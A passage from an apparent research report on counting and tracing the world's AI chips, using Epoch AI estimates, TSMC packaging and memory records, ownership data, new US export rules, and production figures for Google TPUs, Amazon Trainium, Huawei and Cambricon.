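If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those in 2025, they will add at least 25 million H100e and bring the total to at least 45 million. This is an extrapolation and would soon be wrong if the growth rate changed. The cut-off date also matters, because at this growth rate December 2026 alone would add about 3 million H100e, and two accurate counts taken a month apart could differ by more than 6 per cent.

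Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so a cut-off of 31 December falls partway through a quarter. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* assumes that sales were steady within each quarter, so when sales are rising, it counts slightly too many chips as sold before the cut-off.

The total also differs from the number of working chips in several ways:

- It leaves out chip families that Epoch AI considers minor, probably less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power.
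- It includes chips that buyers have received but not yet installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that only 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, assuming that installation takes three months.
- It doesn't subtract retired chips, although Epoch AI expects these to make little difference while sales grow so quickly.
- It omits finished chips that nobody has bought.

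A count of sales leaves out chips that have been made but not sold, and there can be many of them. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had around 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers. Those chips equal 3.5 per cent of the world total.

Analysts can estimate some of this stock from company accounts. When the United States restricted exports of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Companies value inventory at the cost of making it, so Epoch AI divided this amount by the estimated production cost of an H20 and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Independent reports gave the same range. This is encouraging for a method that doesn't depend on selling prices, but few events produce such a clear figure for a single chip model.

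### Using packaging and memory to check the vendors

Production records are most useful in combination. Imagine that a vendor makes only B200s, with 192 gigabytes of memory each, and B300s, with 288. TSMC's records show 1 million finished packages for this vendor, and the memory makers' records show that those packages contain 240 million gigabytes. Two equations then give the number of each model:

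B200s + B300s = 1 million

192 × B200s + 288 × B300s = 240 million

The only solution is 500,000 of each. If the vendor's shipment log and warehouse together account for only 400,000 B300s, the other 100,000 need explaining. An inspector would have to adjust real records for failed packages and spare memory, but could establish the mix of models without knowing any prices. The mix is one of the main guesses in the revenue method.

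Public data allow only a rough version of this check. Epoch AI calculates how much packaging, memory and advanced silicon the chips of four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) must have used, then compares the results with estimates of world supply. In 2025 these chips used about 87 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging and 90 per cent of the world's HBM by value, but only about 10 per cent of advanced silicon. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* uses slightly different timing assumptions and gets over 90 per cent for both packaging and HBM, and about 12 per cent for silicon.

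Total silicon output is almost useless for checking AI chip counts from outside, because a modest error in the number of phone processors would hide any shortfall in AI chips that an inspector might care about. Output of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory is a much better check, because AI chips use nearly all of both.

Estimates of packaging capacity can also help show when the uncounted Blackwells were packaged. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 99 per cent of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025, which left almost no room to package more chips than it had counted. They used 83 and 86 per cent in the next two quarters, so the uncounted Blackwells were probably packaged after March 2025. However, the capacity estimate for the first quarter could well be too low, since TSMC doesn't publish a figure.

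Memory has given the clearest signal so far. In the last quarter of 2024, the four designers' chips accounted for only 64 per cent of HBM supply, leaving about $2.65 billion of memory unexplained. This fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before American export restrictions began in December. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung exported about 7 million stacks to China that month, worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion at Epoch AI's prices. By the next quarter the unexplained share had fallen to 15 per cent. Chip sales alone would not have revealed this, because the buyers had not yet used the memory in chips.

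Other estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's. JP Morgan put Nvidia's use of CoWoS in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, and Epoch AI put it at 187,000. But analysts read the same earnings reports and often each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate sets of company records would be.

The remaining uncertainty is too large for verification. As far as Epoch AI can tell, about 13 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025, or some 84,000 wafers, didn't go to the four designers' chips. If each wafer held 15 large packages, that would be enough for more than 1.2 million chips. Some of the capacity served other designers and some probably stood idle, but outsiders can't tell how much. TSMC could work this out from its records of how many packages it finished for each customer.

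Nvidia's and AMD's own logs would settle most of the other open questions, including how many B100s and L40s Nvidia sold and how many finished chips each company had in its warehouses on the cut-off date. A complete check would need records from only about half a dozen companies. To hide 100,000 chips from this check, a vendor would have to falsify its shipment log, and the records of TSMC in Taiwan and of memory makers in South Korea or the United States would have to contain matching errors.

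## Tracing chips to their owners and locations

Chipmakers' records can show how many chips exist, but they often stop at the first buyer, which may be a server maker rather than the company that ends up with the chips. An inventory team has to trace the chips further to learn which owner has declared fewer than it has. Public information can suggest an owner for most of the world's AI computing power, but researchers have located only about 15 per cent of it.

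### The records a chip leaves behind

Suppose Nvidia sells 8,000 chips to a server maker in Taiwan, which builds them into 1,000 servers. A distributor buys the servers and sells them to a cloud company in Malaysia, which installs them in a rented building. An investigator could look for these records:

| Step | Record | Who holds it | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells the chips | Invoice and packing list | Nvidia | The final owner |
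| The server maker builds the servers | List of the chips in each server | Server maker | Anything after delivery |
| The distributor resells the servers | Invoice, perhaps with server serial numbers | Distributor and buyer | Often the chips' own numbers |
| A government approves the export | Licence application | BIS | Sales that need no licence |
| The servers cross a border | Customs entry | Customs agencies in both countries | Chip model and serial numbers |
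| The cloud company installs them | Building and power permits, lease | Local authorities, utility, landlord | Number and model of chips |
| The cloud company borrows against them | List of collateral | Lender | Chips bought without a loan |
| A chip fails | Warranty claim | Server maker or Nvidia | Chips that never go back for repair |

The server maker's list is probably the most valuable of these because it can connect Nvidia's serial numbers to a finished machine and its buyer. Nvidia has incomplete information about its final customers. According to its annual report, which Epoch AI quotes, Nvidia estimates revenue from indirect customers using purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources. Even full access to Nvidia's files would therefore leave some owners uncertain.

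Serial numbers also help only if inspectors read them from a source that is hard to alter. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes an indictment in which US prosecutors allege that a broker and others used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection. The prosecutors also allege that the 2,107 servers that inspectors counted were non-working dummies. Reading the number electronically from a running chip would be a better test than reading a label, though someone would first have to switch on any chips in storage.

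### Why customs data rarely show chips

Customs agencies classify a chip by the form in which it crosses the border. Under the Harmonized System, the list of codes that most countries use, a loose processor falls under heading 8542 and a complete computer under heading 8471. Eight H100s inside a server therefore go into the same broad category as an ordinary office server. A very high price per machine suggests AI hardware but doesn't identify the model. One chip can also cross several borders, first on its own, then on a circuit board and finally in a server, so adding up the entries could count it three times.

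Many chips designed by US companies never enter the United States. TSMC can make and package a chip in Taiwan, a Taiwanese company can build it into a server, and the server can go straight to Malaysia. Nvidia earns the revenue in California, but US customs has no record of the shipment. BIS may still have a record of an export licence for it, because American export rules also cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

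Nvidia's sales by country cannot replace customs data. Companies headquartered in Taiwan accounted for around 20 per cent of its revenue in its latest financial year, according to Epoch AI. But Nvidia estimates that 76 per cent of the data-centre part of that revenue came from end customers in the United States and Europe. Using the buyer's country as the chips' location would therefore place far too many chips in Taiwan.

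### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

Most of the records above are private, so Epoch AI starts from its estimates of total sales and divides them among the main buyers. For Nvidia's largest customers, it relies on Nvidia's comments to investors. Nvidia said, for example, that its five largest cloud and data-centre customers provided slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026. Epoch AI assumes these are Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and uses analysts' reports and the companies' capital spending to split the total among them.

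Microsoft shows how this works. Analysts put its share of Nvidia's total revenue at about 19 per cent in 2024, which Epoch AI converts to 21 per cent of data-centre revenue. Hyperscalers also pay 5 to 10 per cent less per chip than other buyers, so their money goes further than their share of revenue suggests:

chips per dollar, relative to the average = (1 − market share of hyperscalers × discount) ÷ (1 − discount)

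With hyperscalers making up half the market, this factor is between 1.03 and 1.06. If Nvidia sold 1 million of its main chips outside China, Microsoft would have bought about 216,000 at the smaller discount (1,000,000 × 0.21 × 1.03) and about 223,000 at the larger (1,000,000 × 0.21 × 1.06).

The big buyers' combined share is better established than the split among them. In January 2024 Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, but the research firm Omdia later estimated that it had bought 224,000. Meta never confirmed whether it met its plan, and Omdia's figures may have covered only part of the year. No comparable analyst estimates exist for most of 2025, when Nvidia's sales grew rapidly. But attributing some of Meta's chips to Microsoft doesn't change the number of chips without a known owner.

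Chip holdings are easier to estimate for companies that publish more about their hardware. CoreWeave, the largest cloud company specialising in AI chips, reported that it had 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of power at the end of 2024. During 2025 it disclosed only its power, so Epoch AI used the electricity each chip model needs to estimate that CoreWeave had about 497,000 chips by the end of the year. At assumed rental prices, those chips would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. The match is reassuring but partly luck, because the calculation assumes that customers rented the chips 80 per cent of the time. Assuming 85 per cent would have changed the result by more than the difference between the two revenue figures.

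In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the five American hyperscalers owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google had about 25 per cent, mostly in its own TPUs. Chinese companies had just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rented abroad. The dataset also excludes Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, which Epoch AI considers far less numerous than Google's and Amazon's.

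### How much has a known owner or location

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to divide the world's stock into three groups. They call the units chips, but their total and shares match Epoch AI's figures in H100e, so the numbers are almost certainly H100e:

| Owner | Millions of H100e | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 | 77.7% |
| Chinese companies as a group | 1.12 | 5.5% |
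| Other or unknown | 3.36 | 16.6% |
| Total | 20.2 | 100% |

If the missing 3.36 million H100e consisted entirely of B200s, there would be only about 1.3 million physical chips to find.

Nobody tracked the 15.7 million from the factory to their owners. The match relies on estimated shares of revenue for Nvidia chips and, for TPUs, on Google having historically kept them all and rented them out. That assumption is already failing for newer chips. The AI developer Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs to own itself, and Epoch AI thinks deliveries may have begun in January 2026.

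The "other" group is large, but much of it belongs to companies that an inventory team could identify. It includes dozens of smaller cloud companies and national projects in countries such as Canada, France and Singapore. Tesla, which Epoch AI also puts in this group in its charts, disclosed that it had 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025. Diverted chips are also most likely to be in this group, since Epoch AI believes that most smuggling goes through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies.

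Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million H100e outside the first group, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat this remainder as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is too optimistic, because the estimates for named owners are uncertain too. Epoch AI's estimate for Google's TPUs alone runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100e, and that 1.4 million spread is larger than the remainder. A named owner could also keep some of its chips at a secret site.

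Much less is known about where the chips are. Epoch AI's separate dataset of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the stock, or about 3 million H100e. Its researchers find candidate sites in public sources and confirm the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. They looked only for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more.

Permits and images also reveal a site's power or cooling more readily than its chips. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre's computing equipment needs about 1,472 watts for each H100 and 2,080 for each B200. A site with 100 megawatts for computing could run about 68,000 H100s or 48,000 B200s, and the B200s would provide about 120,000 H100e of compute. An investigator who knew only the site's power supply could misjudge its compute by a factor of nearly two.

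Finding out where chips are should still be easier than finding out who owns them. Microsoft presumably knows where its own servers are, and an inventory team can ask it. For chips in the "other" group, the team first has to identify the owners.

### Owner, operator, user and location

A data centre in Abilene, Texas, shows that several companies can have a claim on the same chips. It is part of Stargate, the programme to build computing capacity for OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, Oracle is reportedly buying all the chips, while Crusoe and Blue Owl own or part-own the site. Oracle therefore owns the chips and, as the cloud provider, operates them. OpenAI uses the chips and, as far as Epoch AI knows, has no stake in the site.

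Epoch AI estimates that Abilene had about 100,000 Blackwell chips, or 250,000 H100e, by September 2025. If Oracle, OpenAI and the landlords made three separate entries for these chips, the world total would count them three times, as 750,000 H100e.

A search of sales records for OpenAI would miss these chips, and a search of property records for Oracle might miss them too. Press reports can also be misleading. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 chips for Abilene. Epoch AI points out that racks of that type usually cost less than $50,000 per chip, so 400,000 chips should cost about $20 billion. The $40 billion may include other equipment or a later expansion.

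Abilene is typical of how some of the largest AI developers work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | Millions of H100e used | 90 per cent range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
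| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Itself |

These chips already appear in the ownership figures, so adding the two datasets together would count about 6 million H100e twice. The estimates of use are much less certain than a count of hardware. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have available, so Epoch AI (2026) often has to infer the amount from their electricity use or spending. The range for DeepMind is so wide because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, other internal work and paying customers.

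### New records from US export rules

Oracle also rents computing power to the Chinese company ByteDance, reportedly from data centres outside China. Until recently, a rental like this required no US licence. BIS had decided in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that providing computing power over a network fell outside its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

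BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use their AI chips to supply a significant amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies to data centres anywhere, and to later transfers of the chips as well as the first export.

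The licensing threshold for remote access to GPUs is 12 million TPP (total processing performance), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 758 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each. A data centre could rent 700 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence, but two linked data centres renting it 700 each would exceed the limit. Because the requirement depends on who will use the chips and where, a licence application should connect the chips, their user and their location in a single file, which few other records do.

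Most of the rule concerns new shipments, so it helps to track the flow of chips more than the existing stock. The main exception is a deadline for data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold. They have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Their applications could be particularly useful for a baseline because they would cover chips already in place. But they will leave out chips held by operators that don't comply, as well as chips that run commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users, which the rule exempts.

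The same rule requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements, so exempt sales should leave a record too. The licence requirement closes a gap seen in a Los Angeles smuggling case that EconoTimes describes. Shipments left the United States with apparently valid paperwork for Malaysia or Singapore, and prosecutors said neither destination required a licence at the time.

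Chips sold openly to China will leave more detailed records. Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. Applicants must list remote users in China and several other countries, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the policy covers only exports from the United States. An H200 made in Taiwan would therefore have to pass through American customs on its way to China, which would create border records that direct shipments from Asia lack.

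Applicants must also show that the total computing power of these exports will not exceed half of what they ship to American customers for use in the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. BIS could use this evidence to check domestic sales, which need no export licence.

Two other rules concern the identity of buyers. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries to check new customers and adds reporting on those that pose a higher risk of diversion. These reports could help identify who ordered a chip with no familiar brand. The other rule would extend export restrictions to affiliates of companies on US control lists, which would give exporters a reason to record who owns their buyers. But BIS's *Extension of the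 Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) suspends it until 10 January 2027.

BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, so its details may change. It has also formally withdrawn the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it never enforced and which would have required licences for exports worldwide. Sales to most countries therefore still need no licence unless the buyer or its customers have ties to China or another restricted country. A sale to a hyperscaler's data centre in Texas needs no licence either. For most of the world's AI chips, the best evidence of ownership will remain the private records of Nvidia, the server makers and the buyers.

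## Counting in-house chips and chips made in China

Google and Amazon design AI chips for their own data centres, so most of these chips never pass through an ordinary sale. According to Epoch AI, the two companies' chips provided between a fifth and just over a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Chips designed in China provided another 4 or 5 per cent. Chinese companies sell many of their chips, but few publish how many they sell. Outsiders have to estimate the numbers for both groups from indirect evidence, and one estimate of Amazon's chips was nearly 80 per cent too high.

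### What an in-house chip leaves behind

Analysts can estimate Nvidia's output from its sales revenue, but Google mostly keeps its TPUs for its own products or rents out time on them, so its accounts show no comparable sales.

A company can still report revenue from its own chips, but the figure depends on how it values them. In April 2026 Amazon put the annual revenue rate of its chip business at over $20 billion, including Graviton, its line of ordinary processors. According to Converge Digest's *Amazon Q1 2026* (2026), Amazon also told investors that the rate would be $50 billion if the business sold chips to Amazon and others as an independent vendor. An inventory team would learn very little by dividing either figure by a price per chip.

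However, neither Google nor Amazon owns a foundry or makes memory, so both have to buy a lot from other companies. That leaves several kinds of evidence:

- payments to design partners, which prepare a chip for manufacture and often order it from the foundry
- manufacturing and packaging orders, mostly at TSMC
- purchases of high-bandwidth memory
- statements to investors
- satellite images of data centres, which help analysts estimate how many chips are inside

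### From Broadcom's revenue to a number of TPUs

Google's main design partner is Broadcom, which orders TPUs from TSMC and sells them to Google. Epoch AI therefore starts with Broadcom's accounts:

| Broadcom's financial year | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from AI semiconductors | $12.2 billion | about $20 billion |
| Share from custom AI chips | 65–70% | about 65% |
| Revenue from custom AI chips | $8–8.5 billion | about $13 billion |
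| Google's part of that | $7–7.5 billion | about $12 billion |

For 2024, Epoch AI could subtract the roughly $987 million that Meta, the other big customer, reported spending with Broadcom. Meta disclosed this only because its board includes Broadcom's chief executive. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that Google accounted for roughly 90 per cent of the custom-chip revenue. This assumption looks reasonable because Google's total capital spending rose by about 75 per cent that year, and applying the same growth to its 2024 TPU spending gives $12 billion to $13 billion.

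The next step is the price. Epoch AI adds up the cost of a TPU's silicon, memory, packaging, circuit board and assembly, then allows for Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

If a TPU v7, which Google released in late 2025, costs $5,000 to make, Google pays $12,500 at a margin of 60 per cent. Epoch AI considers anything from 50 to 65 per cent plausible, which gives prices from $10,000 to about $14,300. A billion dollars would then buy between 70,000 and 100,000 chips. Two outside reports put the price at $12,000 and $13,000, but one research firm put it at only $8,000.

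Epoch AI also has to work out which TPUs Google bought. Its middle price estimate is $4,100 for a v6e, a cheaper chip for running finished models, and $6,000 for a v5p, which is mainly for training. If Google had spent its whole $12 billion on one version in 2025, it could have bought 2.9 million v6es or 2 million v5ps. Little public information exists on the mix, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with TPU experts and analysts. It estimates that Google bought roughly 2 million TPUs a year in both 2024 and 2025. Google spent much more in 2025, but on more expensive chips.

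These guesses affect estimates of the number of TPUs less than estimates of their computing power. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and about how quickly production moved to newer TPUs. The changes raised its estimate of the number of chips by 5 per cent and its estimate of their computing power by 36 per cent. A declaration listing the number of each version would make such guesses unnecessary.

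The method will probably become less reliable. HSBC expected Google's share of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue to fall to 78 per cent in 2026, which leaves more spending by other customers to subtract. Google has also brought in MediaTek as a second design partner. According to The Next Web's *Google launches Ironwood TPU and previews eighth-gen split*, MediaTek is designing one of the two TPUs planned for late 2027. An estimate based only on Broadcom's revenue would miss that chip.

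Production is also growing quickly. Forecasts for 2026 have doubled from about 2 million TPUs to about 4 million, according to Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*. A v7 counts as 2.3 H100e, so 4 million of them would add 9.2 million H100e, at least twice the computing power of all the TPUs Google had at the end of 2025. Forecasts for 2028 vary too widely to be much use. Peddie gives 7 million TPUs, while TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips* reports a forecast of 12 million to 15 million for the ninth generation alone.

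### Why the first Trainium2 estimate was too high

Design partners' revenue is less helpful for counting Amazon's chips. Amazon owns a chip designer, Annapurna Labs, and the outside firms that help it, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn much less from Amazon's Trainium chips than Broadcom does from TPUs. Trainium2 was Amazon's main AI chip in 2025, and Epoch AI therefore based its first estimate of Trainium2 volumes on data centres.

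Epoch AI had good evidence for two large sites that Amazon built for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison, Mississippi. Using satellite images and Amazon's statements, it estimated that the two sites had about 1 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. It then had to guess how many were elsewhere, and in early January 2026 it published a total of 2.5 million.

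On 5 February Amazon announced that it had "1.4 million chips landed". Epoch AI adopted this figure in March, and its methodology now also gives a version of the data-centre calculation:

total = chips at the two sites ÷ Rainier's share of Anthropic's Trainium2s ÷ Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s

The central estimates for the sites are 714,000 and 320,000 chips, or 1.034 million together. Epoch AI put Rainier's share of Anthropic's chips at 70 to 85 per cent and Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s at 60 to 90 per cent. Those ranges alone make a large difference:

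- with both shares at the top, 1.034 million ÷ 0.85 ÷ 0.90 = 1.35 million
- with both at the bottom, 1.034 million ÷ 0.70 ÷ 0.60 = 2.46 million

When the model also allows for errors in the site counts, its estimate is 1.9 million, with a 90 per cent range of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure is near the bottom of that range and Epoch AI's original estimate is near the top.

The main mistake was almost certainly overestimating the number of chips outside the two sites. A total of 2.5 million meant that about 1.5 million were outside them. But Amazon had confirmed nearly 500,000 at New Carlisle by October 2025, so if its total of 1.4 million is right, at most 0.9 million could have been outside New Carlisle. If Epoch AI's site counts are also right, fewer than 0.4 million were outside the two sites.

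Differences in definition and timing explain much less of the gap. "Landed" could mean delivered or already running, and Amazon's figure seems to be for early February, not the end of December. Epoch AI suggests allowing about 10 per cent, or 140,000 chips, for these uncertainties, compared with a gap of 1.1 million.

Evidence from packaging gave a more accurate estimate. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that production in 2024 was about a quarter of that in 2025. Together, these figures give just under 1.4 million chips over the two years. Some of the agreement may be luck, since the forecast was made so early in the year, but it supports using packaging records to check the total. Satellite images could only establish a minimum.

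Amazon corrected the overestimate with one sentence in an earnings release. The error was more than 700,000 H100e, about as much as Epoch AI's estimate for all of Huawei's AI chips from 2024 and 2025.

The number of Amazon's older AI chips, Trainium1 and Inferentia, is still uncertain. The estimates for 2024 imply anywhere from 200,000 to 1 million. These chips are only about 30 per cent as fast as a Trainium2, so even a million of them would provide at most about a fifth of the computing power of Amazon's in-house chips, though they would make up about 40 per cent of the total number.

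Amazon's newer statements cover more chips but give less detail about chip models. Amazon (2026) reported that it had landed more than 2.1 million AI chips in the 12 months to April, over half of them Trainium. At least 1.05 million were therefore Trainiums, but Amazon didn't separate Trainium2 from the newer Trainium3. In October its chief executive said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, according to a Chinese report on the earnings call (鲍, 2026). At that rate it would install about 2.25 million chips a year, again including Nvidia's.

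### Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI

Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips. Epoch AI believes most were from the first two versions, each with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Meta announced four newer models the same month, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. The early chips are therefore a poor guide to how much MTIA will matter later.

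Microsoft has deployed some of its Maia chips, but there seems to be no public count of them, or of the chip that OpenAI has been developing with Broadcom. Epoch AI left MTIA and Maia out of its ownership figures, which was sensible for 2025, but whoever runs an inventory should ask for these chips by name. Otherwise their makers could omit them without contradicting any published total.

### Huawei's output in 2025

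Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C are the most important AI chips designed in China. Estimates of how many Huawei made in 2025 differ by a factor of four, partly because they cover different things. Epoch AI compares figures from the US Commerce Department, Bloomberg, the brokerage Bernstein and SemiAnalysis. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reported a fifth figure, which is a target, in mid-2025.

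| Estimate for 2025 | Ascend chips | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | 200,000 | Perhaps only chips made entirely in China |
| Bloomberg | about 300,000 | 910C only |
| Huawei's reported target | 400,000 | 910B and 910C |
| Bernstein | 700,000 | 350,000 of each |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs |
| Epoch AI | about 800,000 | 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs |

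Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis because its estimate is much more detailed than the others. The two figures are therefore not independent.

Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips with no foreign parts. This could explain most of the gap, because Huawei had a large supply of foreign silicon. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies for companies secretly buying on Huawei's behalf, despite US export controls. Each 910C contains two such dies, so ChinaTalk's totals of about 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs since the start of 2024 would need 1.9 million dies. TSMC's dies could in principle have supplied nearly all of these chips, but some dies fail during packaging and others may still be in storage, so the comparison doesn't show how many dies SMIC, China's leading foundry, made.

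These dies also show that a foundry's records can list the correct quantity but the wrong customer. TSMC's official customer for some of them was a Chinese company called Sophgo, so an inventory team searching TSMC's records for Huawei's name would have missed them. Investigators connected them to Huawei only by taking chips apart.

Converting the chips to H100e adds more uncertainty. Published speeds for the 910B differ by more than 40 per cent. Huawei has published no 8-bit speed for the 910C, so Epoch AI assumes it is twice the 16-bit speed. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 530,000 H100e, with a range of 450,000 to 620,000.

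Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double production of the 910C to about 600,000 chips in 2026. But Epoch AI thinks Huawei had already made about that many in 2025, and if that's right, the plan would mean no growth.

Most of the other news from 2026 is about market share. Huawei's Eric Xu has said that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to take nearly the whole market. Neither claim can be used to count chips, because Huawei's share would rise even with flat production if Nvidia sold less. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admits it can't make enough chips to meet demand. Its sales should therefore be close to its output, and foundry and memory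 records would be a good way to estimate both.

### Cambricon and the smaller Chinese designers

Unlike Huawei, Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer listed in Shanghai, publishes how many chips it produces and sells. According to its annual report for 2025, it produced 127,673 chips and sold 117,436, so its inventory grew by about 10,000 chips.

The totals include small chips for devices outside data centres, so Epoch AI estimates their number from revenue and subtracts it. In 2024 these chips brought in 6.54 million yuan, and Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon sold about 13,900 of them at 471 yuan each. In 2025 they brought in 3.39 million yuan, or about 7,200 chips at the same price. That leaves 110,232 sales of the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's main AI chip. If the small-chip estimate were wrong by half, the Siyuan 590 total would change by only about 3 per cent.

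Epoch AI's estimate for 2024, about 25,000 chips, is also consistent with independent evidence. Cambricon said that one unnamed customer provided 79 per cent of its revenue that year. Many people believe the customer was ByteDance, and separate reports say ByteDance bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s, which would be 80 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate.

Cambricon's openness doesn't help much with the Chinese total because the company is too small. Each Siyuan 590 counts as roughly 0.26 H100e, so Cambricon's 2025 sales amount to about 29,000 H100e, around 5 per cent of Huawei's. Bloomberg reports a target of 500,000 chips for 2026, of which up to 300,000 would be the Siyuan 590 and its successor. The next annual report should show how close Cambricon came.

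ChinaTalk adds estimates for nine other companies to those for Huawei. The largest are Alibaba's T-Head, with 470,000 chips, and Baidu's Kunlunxin, with 200,000. The total for all Chinese-designed chips is about 2.4 million, or 904,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e. Huawei accounts for about half of the chips but more than three quarters of the computing power. Several smaller designers plan to list their shares, and ChinaTalk expects their prospectuses to give better figures for revenue and shipments.

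### How much memory China can get

Much of the high-bandwidth memory in Chinese AI chips has come from abroad. A 910C has 128 gigabytes of it, which would take eight 16-gigabyte stacks. If the estimated 7 million stacks that Samsung exported to China in December 2024 were that size, they alone would be enough for about 875,000 of these chips.

Samsung's records could therefore help set an upper limit on how many chips Chinese companies have made with imported memory. The records don't cover memory from Chinese factories, and there seems to be no reliable public figure for how much those factories produced in 2026. As Chinese memory replaces the imported stock, a check based on foreign suppliers will miss more and more chips.

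### What inspectors could still trace

Vendor records are a weaker check on in-house chips. An inspector can compare Microsoft's declaration of its Nvidia chips with Nvidia's shipment log, but for most TPUs Google would write both documents. Independent evidence has to come from further up the supply chain. That evidence is currently good, because Google would find it very hard to hide a large number of TPUs from Broadcom, TSMC and the memory makers all at once.

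The owner of a TPU used to be obvious, but outside sales are growing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic plans to buy about 600,000 TPUs in 2026, or 10 to 20 per cent of the year's production. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (2026), Google's parent company now reports demand for TPUs from nearly 100 customers, though some may only want to rent. Amazon intends to offer Trainium outside its own cloud from late 2027. Invoices from these sales will help an inventory, but the sales will also make the chips harder to trace.

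Manufacturing could also spread to more foundries. Tom's Hardware's *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028* reports an analyst's suggestion that Google may need Intel's foundry to meet its production goals. If Google does use Intel, an inventory team would need Intel's records as well as TSMC's, which is inconvenient but manageable.

Chips made in China are harder to count because SMIC makes Cambricon's chips and now most of Huawei's, and China controls SMIC's records. Unless Beijing discloses them, outsiders will have only TSMC's records of old dies, data on foreign memory exports and listed companies' reports, and most of this information is about the past. Even an accurate count of SMIC's wafers would leave a wide range for the number of working dies. Blablová and Rahman report that fewer than half of SMIC's advanced dies work, compared with about 90 per cent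 at TSMC. If SMIC's wafers held 1 million Ascend dies, 300,000 would be usable at a success rate of 30 per cent and 500,000 at 50 per cent.

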